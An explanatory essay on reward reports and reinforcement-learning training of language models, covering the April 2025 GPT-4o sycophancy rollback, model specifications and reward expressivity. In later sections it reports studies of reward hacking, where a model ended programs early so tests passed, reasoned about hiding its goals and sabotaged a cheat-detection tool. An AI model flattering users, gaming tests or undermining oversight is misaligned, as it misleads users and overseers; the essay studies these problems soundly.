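OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained the models in ChatGPT. Engineers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it to imitate good replies written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, with rewards from a variety of sources.

The classic source is human comparison. People see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. They can't do this for every reply during training, so engineers fit a reward model to their choices. This is a second model that reads a prompt and a reply and returns a single score. The usual formula for fitting it is

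$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two replies. If the reward model gives the frank reply about the café 1.8 and the flattering one 0.7, the gap is 1.1, and the formula predicts that people will prefer the frank reply 75% of the time. If they actually choose it only 60% of the time, fitting will shrink the gap to about 0.4.

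The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 11.8 and 10.7 would give the same prediction, so a score means nothing by itself. The formula also can't show whether a figure of 75% means that every rater leans mildly towards frankness or that a quarter of them firmly prefer flattery. The reward model gets the same gap of 1.1 in both cases, which is a reason for the report to state how often raters disagreed and who they were.

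Next, the language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The standard objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The first term is the average reward for replies $y$ to prompts $x$. In the second, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the probabilities of the new policy $\pi$ have moved from those of the starting model $\pi_0$. It is zero when the two are identical, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. Engineers include this penalty because a reward model is reliable only for replies similar to those that people compared. Without it, training may drift towards strange text that the reward model scores highly.

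For a given prompt, the best policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each reply by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Say the starting model chooses only between the two café replies, and gives the frank one 30% of the time. With the gap of 1.1, training leads to these results:

| Value of $\beta$ | Frank replies after training |
|---|---|
| 5 | 35% |
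| 1 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 99% |

All three chatbots have the same reward model. Someone with a complete copy of it, but not $\beta$, couldn't tell whether the company was running the first chatbot or the last. A low $\beta$ looks best here only because the raters preferred the better answer. If they had preferred flattery, a low $\beta$ would have produced the worst of the three.

### Other sources of reward

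By 2025, human comparisons were one of several sources of reward. OpenAI says that when choosing rewards, it considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published guidelines, and whether users like them. It adds that the relative weights of the rewards shape the resulting behaviour, but does not give the weights.

For code and mathematics, a program can often check the model's answers. It runs the code against a set of tests or compares the final answer with the known one. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero in this way, with additional reward for laying out the reasoning in a required format. These checks are less reliable when the tasks are harder. Suppose the tests wrongly pass 2% of faulty programs. If the model solves 10% of its tasks, another 1.8% of its attempts earn reward by mistake, so about 15% of the rewarded programs are faulty. If the tasks are so hard that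 it solves only 1%, about 66% of the rewarded programs are faulty, even with the same tests.

A rubric is a list of criteria with points for each, and it suits questions without a single correct answer. For a question about chest pain, a rubric might award 5 points for advising the user to call an ambulance and 1 point for each of five relevant facts. A reply that only advises calling an ambulance scores 5, and so does a reply that lists all five facts but never mentions an ambulance. Even if doctors wrote every criterion, they may not have intended the two replies to score the same.

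Someone has to apply the rubric, and the grader is usually another language model. Such AI judges can also compare replies without a rubric, following general instructions. They are cheap and quick, but when a company upgrades its judge, the reward changes even though nobody has edited a word of the criteria. A useful report would state the following:

| Source of reward | What the report should state |
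|---|---|
| Human comparisons | Who the raters were, their instructions, how often they disagreed, the age of the data |
| User ratings | What share of users rate replies, which conversations the company excludes, whether the same ratings also decide releases |
| Automatic checks | Kinds of task, what the tests cover, how often they pass faulty work, how often the model succeeds |
| Rubrics | The criteria and points, who wrote them, some replies that scored well and shouldn't have |
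| AI judges | The judge's name and version, its instructions, how often it agrees with people |

The report would also need to explain how the developers combined the rewards. They should give the typical spread of each reward along with its weight. Suppose the reward model and the automatic tests each count for half. A test gives 0 or 1, while the reward model's scores for two replies might easily differ by 3, so the reward model would usually determine which reply scores higher.

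### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI changed the mixture of rewards for GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI had to withdraw the new version within days. It was sycophantic, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as single-mindedly pursuing human approval, especially through flattery and agreement. OpenAI acknowledged that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

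| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | It completed the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Staff concluded that the model was misbehaving and, late that night, changed its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before every conversation |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
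| Tuesday 29 April | It published a first explanation |
| Friday 2 May | It published a longer one |

The first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, which amounts to too short a horizon. It mentions thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a routine part of teaching the models. The second explanation says the update added another reward based on those ratings. Willison (2025), a software developer who had called the first account "relatively thin", compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

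Besides the ratings, OpenAI had also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and how it took in fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

The café example shows how this can happen. Suppose each of three changes adds 0.4 to the score of the flattering reply, and $\beta$ is 0.2:

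| Changes included | Lead of the frank reply | Frank replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 99% |
| Any one | 0.7 | 93% |
| Any two | 0.3 | 66% |
| All three | −0.1 | 21% |

A team that tested each change separately would find a small drop every time, from 99% to 93%, and might well accept it for the benefits. (The numbers are invented, and OpenAI's changes were surely not equal in size.) OpenAI also tested the combined model, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy.

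The other evidence was mostly encouraging. The model did well on fixed sets of test questions. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the testers didn't name it, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI chose to go by the users' approval rather than the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

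The users' approval was weaker evidence than it looked, because engineers had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI says its A/B tests also draw on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so managers released the model partly because of the same signal. The testers had only their impressions, but those were the one source of evidence that didn't depend on whether users were pleased.

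### The report entries before and after

The table below fills in the relevant entries as OpenAI could have written them. The middle column uses only what the company could have known before the release. That includes the general danger of user ratings, because researchers at Anthropic had reported in 2023 that people and reward models sometimes rate a flattering answer above a correct one.

| Entry | 24 April 2025 | 2 May 2025 |
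|---|---|---|
| Metrics in the reward | Existing rewards, plus a new one from users' ratings, with the weight of each | Under revision, to give more weight to long-term satisfaction |
| Known failure modes | Ratings may favour agreeable replies; we expect the primary reward to prevent this | The combined changes weakened the primary reward, and it didn't |
| Oversight metrics | Sycophancy: no test in the release process | Tests for sycophancy to join the release process |
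| Evaluation validity | Users like the model, but their ratings are also part of the reward; some testers find it slightly off | The A/B test lacked the signals to detect sycophancy |
| Update triggers | None for personality | Problems of behaviour can block a release, even if the A/B test looks good |
| Changelog | We expect more proactive replies and no increase in flattery | Withdrawn from 28 April |

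The oversight entry would probably have helped most. The team knew about sycophancy and had published guidelines against it, but nobody had to record before the release that there was no test for it. Once someone has written that down, a test is the obvious next step, and a simple one would have been quick to build. For instance, staff could have given both versions a hundred bad plans like the café one and counted how many each praised.

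The entry on metrics in the reward would have been less useful inside the company, because the engineers already knew they had added the ratings. It would have been the most useful line in the report for outsiders, who would have known from the first day what to look for.

A reward report might not have stopped the release. OpenAI's managers released the model despite a warning from their own testers, so they might have done the same after reading "some testers find it slightly off" in a report. The row on triggers includes the change that addresses this, which is OpenAI's commitment to block releases based on qualitative signals even when the A/B test looks good.

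### Release notes as a changelog

On 25 April, users got an entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* that mentioned "subtle changes" to the way GPT-4o responded, which made it "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". OpenAI later admitted that the notes contained too little information. It had been franker about the problem in an entry from August 2024, where it wrote that it would like to tell users exactly how the replies had changed, but that measuring and describing such changes still required research.

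Some later entries come closer to what Gilbert and colleagues wanted. In one, OpenAI explains that it withdrew a version of its o4-mini model in June 2025, after less than a week, because automatic monitoring had detected more replies that set off content flags. In another, it explains that a change in January 2026 had accidentally reduced how long GPT-5.2 could think in its "Extended" setting, and that it corrected this on 4 February.

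The notes still cover behaviour much better than causes. In March 2026, an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…" at the end of replies. The model may have learned to write like that from some reward for continued conversation, or from the internet, where such phrases are common. Each cause would need a different remedy, and the entry gives no indication of which it was.

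### OpenAI's Model Spec

The guidelines against sycophancy were in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI released a first draft in May 2024 and has revised it repeatedly, with dated versions that anyone can compare. The latest revision, from 29 October 2026, organises the guidance around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The revision also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so are little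 help in hard cases.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) covers several parts of a reward report well. It states the system's purpose and sets out a "chain of command" that determines whose instructions take priority when OpenAI, a developer and a user want different things. It also names some ways a model can fail. The version in force when the sycophantic update came out includes "misaligned goals" among its risks, with the example of an assistant that deletes every file when a user asks it to clean up the desktop. The proposed remedy begins with the assistant carefully following the chain of command. That may help with a misunderstood request, but a model can't correct a bad reward by following instructions more carefully.

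OpenAI deliberately leaves the reward out of its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document "an interface, not an implementation", and explains that the training recipe may change even when the desired behaviour does not. This is sensible for a statement of intent, but it means the Spec can't replace a reward report. The April 2025 update changed the recipe but not the desired behaviour. The Spec discouraged sycophancy before, during and after the update, so it needed no revision, and comparing its versions would not have revealed what went wrong.

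The gap is wider because the Spec describes some behaviour that the models don't yet show. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), OpenAI usually aims to describe behaviour up to three months in the future, and it acknowledged when it published the October revision that its current models did not yet fully reflect the text. The company gives four reasons why a model may depart from the Spec: training may lag behind, it may accidentally teach the wrong thing, it can't cover every situation, and a model may learn to give good answers for unintended reasons. Users who notice ChatGPT flattering them can see that it has broken the Spec, but they can't tell which of these reasons explains it.

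*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's tests for how well models follow the Model Spec. These tests would fit into the evaluation part of a reward report. Newer models do better on them, though OpenAI notes that a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by rules it wrote after training them.

One passage in the Spec does concern the target of training. In a section added in September 2025, under the heading "No other objectives", OpenAI commits itself to optimising replies for users' benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that does them no good. This strong promise is the nearest the Spec comes to a reward entry, but outsiders can't check it without knowing the rewards. They would also need to know what happens in the second loop, since the results OpenAI consulted in its 2025 A/B tests included usage patterns. If usage patterns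 still influence which model it releases, OpenAI should explain how it distinguishes use that benefits users from use that doesn't.

Nathan Lambert, one of the inventors of the reward report, welcomed the first draft of the Spec in Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions*. He ranked it very high among the things that companies could realistically disclose about this kind of training. He wrote that preference data often come with complicated contracts, and that releasing a reward model is more risk and trouble than it is worth for the few researchers who could study one. Lambert concedes a lot here, but most of the questions in a reward report don't require a company to release its reward model. OpenAI could have disclosed in one sentence that it had begun to reward thumbs-up ratings, as it did a week later.

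### Claude's constitution

Anthropic calls its equivalent document a constitution. In January 2026 it published a long version, which replaced a list of principles from 2023. Anthropic wrote this version mainly for Claude to read, whereas OpenAI describes people as the primary audience of the Model Spec. Much of the constitution therefore consists of reasons. For example, it explains why Claude should care about users' long-term interests, and why it should avoid flattering people or encouraging them to rely on it in ways they wouldn't endorse on reflection.

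The constitution contains a little more about training than the Spec. Anthropic explains that it trains Claude to predict and understand the constitution, and that it draws on the constitution when generating and grading training data. In later stages, Claude learns from documents and stories about Claude, then from examples of an AI behaving well, and then through reinforcement learning, both to improve its performance on tasks and to strengthen the character Anthropic wants. Readers can learn from this that the constitution influences the reward, but a company could still double the weight on coding tests without editing its constitution. Readers also can't learn which model does the grading, how a judgement about honesty becomes a number, or how that number compares with the reward for passing a coding test.

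The text may also affect what a model learns from later training, which the template of Gilbert and colleagues hardly anticipates. In a toy experiment, Anthropic trained models on different specifications of their values, then gave them identical training on preferences about cheese. Each model generalised in line with its own specification. In more realistic tests, this kind of preparation helped training on short, simple conversations improve behaviour in complicated tasks. So two models with the same examples and the same scores can end up with different values because of the documents they were trained on earlier. A reward report for a language model should therefore list the documents about intended behaviour used in its training, with their versions and dates.

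### Rewards in system cards

Companies also publish a system card with each major model. OpenAI uses its cards to describe safety testing, and smaller updates like the one of 25 April 2025 may not get one. Its August 2025 card for GPT-5 does disclose a reward. After the problems with sycophancy in GPT-4o, engineers scored the new model's replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052.

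That is good for users but complicates the report. In April, sycophancy should have been an oversight metric. By August it had become a performance metric and, like late-night viewing in the video app, was no longer a reliable check. A careful entry would state whether the same scorer supplied the reward and graded the test. It would also name a separate check, such as asking people some weeks later whether the advice had been good.

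## Where the reinforcement-learning vocabulary falls short

When OpenAI turned a sycophancy score into a reward for GPT-5, the words "reward" and "policy" fitted the case exactly. They fit MovieLens less comfortably, because a few researchers there set the weights by hand. Gilbert and colleagues use the same words for both. They never set out the argument for this in one place, but it seems to have three steps:

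1. People who keep updating a system towards certain metrics act much like a learning algorithm, so one can describe the whole arrangement as an agent maximising a reward.
2. The reward, the features and the environment largely explain what this agent does.
3. A record of all three therefore helps outsiders hold the company to account.

### Human-driven RL

Gilbert and colleagues use reinforcement learning partly as a metaphor when they call the work of engineers "human-driven RL". They don't mention managers, who often make the final decision on an update, as happened with GPT-4o.

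Any company can be described as maximising a reward. If everything it did is assigned a reward of 1, and everything it could have done instead is assigned 0, then it has maximised its reward. Because this works for every company, the description gives no information about a particular one.

The description is informative only if it could be wrong. Suppose managers of the video app judge updates by watch time and complaints, and accept up to a $w$% rise in complaints for each 1% rise in watch time. In January they reject an update that would raise watch time by 2% and complaints by 5%, so $2w < 5$ and $w$ is below 2.5. In March they accept one that raises watch time by 1% and complaints by 4%, so $w$ is above 4. No fixed weight fits both decisions. The decisions may differ because a rival launched in February or somebody new chaired the meeting.

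A defender could reply that the weights depend on circumstances, which are part of the state. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes this argument about animals, whose hunger and thirst matter more or less at different times. The reply is fair if someone can state the rule in advance, such as "watch time counts double when growth falls below 3%". If the managers infer the rule afterwards from their own decisions, the description again fits any decisions they could have made.

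The better reply is that the vocabulary helps people ask questions, even if it doesn't explain how companies behave. In an appendix to the white paper, Gilbert and colleagues translate several ordinary methods into reinforcement-learning terms and look at what each leaves out. For a video app, their results come to roughly this:

| Method | What the app does | What its designers leave out |
|---|---|---|
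| Online learning | It updates its predictions of a user's taste after every video | Any effect of the predictions on what the user does next |
| Active learning | It also picks some videos in order to learn more about that taste | Any effect of those picks on the taste itself |
| Contextual bandit | It picks the video with the best expected reward, and sometimes explores | Any effect of today's pick on tomorrow's user |
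| Offline reinforcement learning | It learns a policy from old records, without trying anything new | Whatever has changed since the records were made |

A company that says it "uses AI to personalise recommendations" could be running any of these. Describing the system in reinforcement-learning terms reveals differences that matter to users. A contextual bandit can still hack its reward, but it cannot plan a manipulation that takes weeks to increase its reward. An offline learner is less likely to discover new hacks but more likely to become outdated.

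The reinforcement-learning vocabulary is less useful for describing the managers. As a test, they could write down at the start of a quarter how they intend to trade watch time against complaints, then compare this with what they approve. If the two don't match, the report should record the mismatch. It should also name the people who made the decisions, because the word "agent" makes them easy to forget.

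### A rule that no reward can express

Even with a real learning algorithm and a designer who knows exactly what they want, the right reward may not exist. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learner, Bob, using only rewards. The rewards have to be "Markov", meaning each depends only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. Alice can define a task by listing the policies she would accept, and the researchers ask whether she can always find a reward that ranks those policies, and no others, highest.

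She can't, and the proof takes only a few lines. Suppose a ride-hailing company serves two districts. Each morning its software sets the price in the north, either high or low, and then the price in the south. The city will accept high prices in both districts or low prices in both, but not a mixture. The designer can attach a reward to each price in each district, and a policy's score is the sum of the two rewards it collects. Here are three attempts:

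| Rewards | Both high | Both low | North high, south low | North low, south high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 for high and 1 for low, in both districts | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| North: 3 for high, 1 for low. South: 1 for high, 3 for low | 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 for every price | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The first ranks one acceptable policy best and the other worst. The second ranks both acceptable policies equally, but ranks a forbidden one above them. The third ranks all the policies equally.

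No other numbers would do better. Write $N_H$ and $N_L$ for the rewards for high and low prices in the north, and $S_H$ and $S_L$ for those in the south. Then

$$(N_H + S_H) + (N_L + S_L) = (N_H + S_L) + (N_L + S_H)$$

because both sides contain the same four numbers. The left side adds up the scores of the two acceptable policies, and the right side those of the two forbidden ones. If both acceptable policies beat both forbidden ones, the left side would have to be larger, and it never is. Discounting the south's rewards doesn't help, since it changes both sides equally. And if the two acceptable policies tie for the best score, high and low must be equally good in the north, and equally good in the south, so the mixtures are optimal too.

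Abel and colleagues use the opposite rule, that the learner must take a different action in each of two states. They give another example that is easier to picture: a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever it picks.

Such cases aren't rare, at least among random tasks. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time for small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no matching reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. But companies don't choose their aims at random, so these results don't show how often a product team would have this problem. According to *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), the 2021 paper by Abel and colleagues gives a counterexample for each type of task it considers, but no general account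 of which tasks a reward can express.

Abel and colleagues also provide efficient algorithms that either find a suitable reward for Alice or establish that none exists. They tried one on a standard test world, a four-by-three grid with a flag and a fire, where the learner slips sideways 35% of the time. The usual reward is +1 for the flag and −1 for the fire. Alice wanted one of two extremely cautious policies, which never step towards the fire. With the usual reward, the learner learned something close to these but not quite the same, while with the algorithm's reward it learned exactly what she wanted. However, Alice had to know the whole environment and list the policies she would accept, which nobody could do for YouTube.

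### Adding memory

A simple way to fix the pricing problem is to include the price already set in the north in the state the software uses in the south. The designer can then give a reward of 1 when the second price matches the first and 0 when it doesn't, so both acceptable policies score 1 and both mixtures score 0. *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) resolves its own counterexample with this kind of addition. *Rewarding Behaviors*, a paper from the 1990s, had already presented an algorithm that automatically converts a problem whose rewards depend on past events into an equivalent one with ordinary rewards.

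With this repair, an engineer who trims the state to save memory could make the pricing rule impossible to express, even if the reward formula stays the same. A changelog that tracks only the formula would show no change. Readers of a reward report therefore have to read the reward and environment entries together, and a change to either is a reason to check both.

Abel and colleagues prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments, but no single reward that works in both. A designer who doesn't know which environment the system will end up in, or whether that environment will change, may be unable to write a reward that is sure to work.

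### What the reward hypothesis requires

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly what the hypothesis assumes, but neither confirms nor refutes it.

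They start from preferences over everything that might happen, including lotteries between outcomes. A reward that depends only on the latest step, together with a discount that may vary from step to step, can reproduce these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

- Completeness: given any two prospects, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.
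- Independence: mixing A and B with the same chance of some third prospect doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: each possible first step multiplies the difference in value between any two continuations by a factor of its own, from 0 to 1.

The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classic theory of rational choice. They guarantee that some reward exists, but it might depend on the entire history, which a real system may not be able to store or compute. The fifth condition makes it possible to define a reward on single steps.

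The pricing rule breaks the fifth. Let $t$ be the price in the north, let $A$ and $B$ stand for high and low prices in the south, and let $u$ be the value of a sequence. The condition requires

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

After a high price in the north, the city wants a high one in the south, so the left side must be positive. After a low price it must be negative. But the bracket on the right is the same in both cases, and the discount $\gamma(t)$ is never negative, so the right side can't change sign.

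Hard limits cause a different kind of trouble, which memory doesn't fix. Suppose the video app should maximise watch time while keeping late-night viewing by teenagers to at most 5 minutes an evening on average. Plan A gives 40 minutes of viewing, 4 of them late. Plan B gives 60, with 8 late, so it breaks the limit and A is better. Plan C gives 20, with none late. Now suppose the app uses plan C on half of all evenings, picked at random:

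| | Minutes watched | Late minutes | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A every evening | 40 | 4 | Yes |
| B every evening | 60 | 8 | No |
| A half the time, C half the time | 30 | 2 | Yes |
| B half the time, C half the time | 40 | 4 | Yes |

Mixing in C makes B better than A. This reversal breaks the independence condition, so no reward that the app maximises on average can reproduce it. For example, if the reward includes a penalty for each late minute, the app prefers A in both comparisons when the penalty is worth more than 5 minutes of viewing, B in both when it is worth less, and neither when it is worth exactly 5.

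Bowling and colleagues discuss problems of this type, and *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* makes a similar point about bodies. An animal with several needs could still be maximising one number, but body temperature has lethal limits, and staying within them is more like passing a test than earning points. Similarly, a company can weigh ten aims in one formula, so the common complaint that it has too many aims for one number is slightly inaccurate. The difficulty arises when some of those aims are limits, which a report should state separately from the weights.

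All this concerns whether a suitable reward exists. It doesn't show that any company's preferences meet the five conditions, or that its staff have found the reward if they do. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) argues that a reward of 7 means nothing until one knows which ways of behaving it ranks above which others. On this view, the formula is a notation for that ranking, and a good reward entry would state some of the ranking in plain words. For the freeway controller, a city official learns very little from "a weight of 0.1 on close following", but learns what they need to know from "we would let ten cars tailgate to gain 1 metre per second".

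### What a trained model pursues

Even a reward that expresses the designers' aim perfectly may not explain what the system does. Abel and colleagues distinguish between a reward's role in defining the task and its role in giving the learner signals along the way that help it learn. They study only the first role, but most of the difficulty in practice comes from the second.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, that reward shapes a system's habits but doesn't guarantee that the system will come to want reward. If somebody trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, each press strengthens whatever computations led up to that moment. Those were probably about rubbish, bins and arms, and needn't have been about the button. Similarly, most people know heroin would be intensely rewarding and avoid it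 for that reason.

The argument against treating reward as a system's goal is strongest for systems that learn habits by trial and error. DeepMind's MuZero, by contrast, predicts future rewards and searches for moves that lead to more of them, so its reward explains much of its behaviour. For a language model, it is safer to treat the reward as a cause of its behaviour than as a description of its goal.

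In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, dodging obstacles as competently as before.

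The reward in this experiment was correct, but "get the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same score on every training level. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, the failure became much rarer.

Gilbert and colleagues could best reply that their template covers more than the reward. An environment entry stating that "the coin is always at the right-hand end" would have revealed the problem, but to write it, the designers would have had to notice that this fact mattered. Noticing the relevant facts is harder with a language model's training data, which has many more facts to list than a level of CoinRun.

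### What carries over from training

Two Anthropic studies show how much can depend on facts the template barely mentions. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They took a model that had learned to predict text and gave it documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending a program early so the tests appear to pass. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's training, chosen because they were vulnerable to such tricks.

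The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its answers included reasoning about how to hide them. When they asked for help with a tool to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chats, but the problems persisted in more complicated tasks.

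The researchers then changed only the training instructions about cheating. When a line presented cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated on over 99% of tasks, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. A plausible explanation is that cheating against instructions also teaches a model that it is the sort of system that breaks rules, whereas cheating with permission doesn't.

This is awkward for the second step of the argument. Two models had the same tasks and the same reward, and both cheated almost all the time, but they behaved very differently elsewhere because of a sentence in a prompt. One could call the prompt part of the observations, and in a formal sense it is. But few people filling in an entry on observations would think to copy out the instructions that the model saw in training. (The study shows what can happen, not how often. The researchers taught the model the tricks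 and picked tasks where they would work.)

Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied the opposite problem of how to make good behaviour carry over. They compared several kinds of training on older Claude models. When they trained a model directly on cases similar to a test of fictional dilemmas, it did better on that test but not on separate audits. When they trained it to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma oneself. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well also helped.

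A reader who knew only the rewards might have guessed the reverse, since training on cases like the test seems the most direct way to do well on it. A report on a language model should therefore include the instructions used in training, word for word where possible, as well as the documents about intended behaviour. It should also describe how much the test cases differ from the training cases, because a good score on familiar cases may be weak evidence of how the model will handle unfamiliar ones.

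### Disputes over aims

The third step, from a record to accountability, assumes that somebody can state what the system ought to do. Gilbert and colleagues doubt this. They note that society handles the problems of driving in different ways: a public agency repairs potholes, people tolerate road rage although it is rude, and manslaughter is a crime. A reward function would score all three on one scale. They reject the idea that makers of self-driving cars could "figure out" the right reward for a city, because deciding what counts as a good outcome is a job for politics.

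Gilbert had argued this at greater length with Roel Dobbe and Yonatan Mintz in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They think no mathematical formalism can remove the vagueness of words such as "safe", and they distinguish several sources of it. People may lack information about what is safe, in which case more research will help. Different communities may use the word differently, so they need to talk to one another. Or the values at stake may have no common scale, so somebody has to make a choice that others can still challenge.

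The freeway controller's reward, for example, counts drivers' speed but not the noise on residential streets. To include the noise, engineers would need to know how many seconds of drivers' time a quiet night is worth. Drivers and residents would give different answers, and measuring the noise more accurately wouldn't resolve their disagreement. Leaving noise out still answers the question, because it gives noise a weight of zero, which is the weight drivers would prefer.

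This is a failure of what Bowling and colleagues call the completeness condition. They distinguish being indifferent between two options from having no preference, and cite the philosopher Ruth Chang on the difficulty of comparing justice with mercy. A standard way to tell the two apart is to improve one option slightly. If officials were indifferent between a fast plan and a quiet one, making the fast plan one second faster would lead them to prefer it. If they still can't choose, they weren't indifferent, and no weight represents their view.

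Gilbert and colleagues can reply that they never meant the report to settle such disputes. They call the choice of what to optimise "a political decision", and they want stakeholders to use the report to contest it. This is a good reply, but it changes what the entries should contain. An entry on the weights would resemble the minutes of a meeting more than a specification, recording the weights each party wanted, who decided, on what authority, and when the others can raise the matter again. The freeway report records little more than that the stakeholders agreed, which would not be enough.

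### Advice that people can ignore

Gilbert and colleagues concede that how software presents advice to doctors may distort their judgement in ways that a pure reinforcement-learning view does not capture. They still think a report could reveal unforeseen harms.

Suppose the software advises on 1,000 patients and is wrong about 100 of them. These invented figures show what adding a persuasive paragraph of reasoning might do:

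| | Without the paragraph | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice that doctors follow | 40 | 60 |
| Right advice that doctors reject | 50 | 20 |
| Patients who get the wrong treatment | 90 | 80 |

The software is right 90% of the time in both columns, so a report on its accuracy would show no difference. A report that mentioned only the wrong advice would make the paragraph look harmful, although here it helps on balance. Readers need to know both rates and which mistakes are worse.

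Reinforcement-learning terms could describe the doctor as part of the environment, with some probability of following each piece of advice. This works mathematically, but it leaves out the doctor's duty to the patient and ability to explain or regret a decision. A report that represents the doctor only as a probability has no obvious place to record whether they had time to read the advice, or whether their hospital discouraged them from overruling the software.

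### Which entries survive

None of these objections is fatal to the template, but each makes some entries less informative than they look:

| Objection | Entries that lose value | Entries that keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Managers' aims shift | A fixed set of weights for deciding on updates | Metrics used to approve updates, with dates and names |
| Some aims have no reward on single steps | The reward formula by itself | The formula read with the environment entry, including what the system remembers |
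| Some aims are limits | Weights and penalties | Performance standards and update triggers |
| Models may learn something other than the reward | Purpose and reward, as forecasts of behaviour | Data flow, training instructions, and tests in unfamiliar situations |
| People disagree about the aims | A purpose written as if everyone shared it | Stakeholders and recourse, if they record who objected |
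| A person may ignore the advice | The software's own accuracy | Oversight metrics for the person and the software together |

Training instructions are the only item in the right-hand column without its own entry in the template. Gilbert and colleagues could fit them under data flow, but a separate line would be harder to overlook.

The changelog is the part least affected when the reinforcement-learning vocabulary doesn't fit. The truth of an entry such as "On 3 March we doubled the weight on replies, and complaints rose by a fifth in the following month" doesn't depend on what the model was really optimising for, or on whether anybody calls the company an agent. The reason given for the change is less reliable, because it usually includes a theory about what effect the reward would have.

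## What laws and regulators already require

In their white paper, Gilbert and colleagues match each kind of feedback with a branch of law: control feedback with antitrust, behaviour feedback with liability, and exogenous feedback with administrative law. They were writing in 2022, mainly about the United States. The European Union has since passed the AI Act, which includes a duty to state what some systems optimise, although much of the Act doesn't apply yet.

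### Antitrust and administrative law

The antitrust argument starts from the idea that a dominant company can steer a market much as a controller steers its environment. Gilbert and colleagues imagine a self-driving car company that wants to optimise traffic across a whole city. Once its fleet covered a large enough area, courts could treat the company as a common carrier, a business such as a railway that has to serve everyone on fair terms. Regulators could also inspect the cars' sensor inputs to make sure they didn't exclude some road users.

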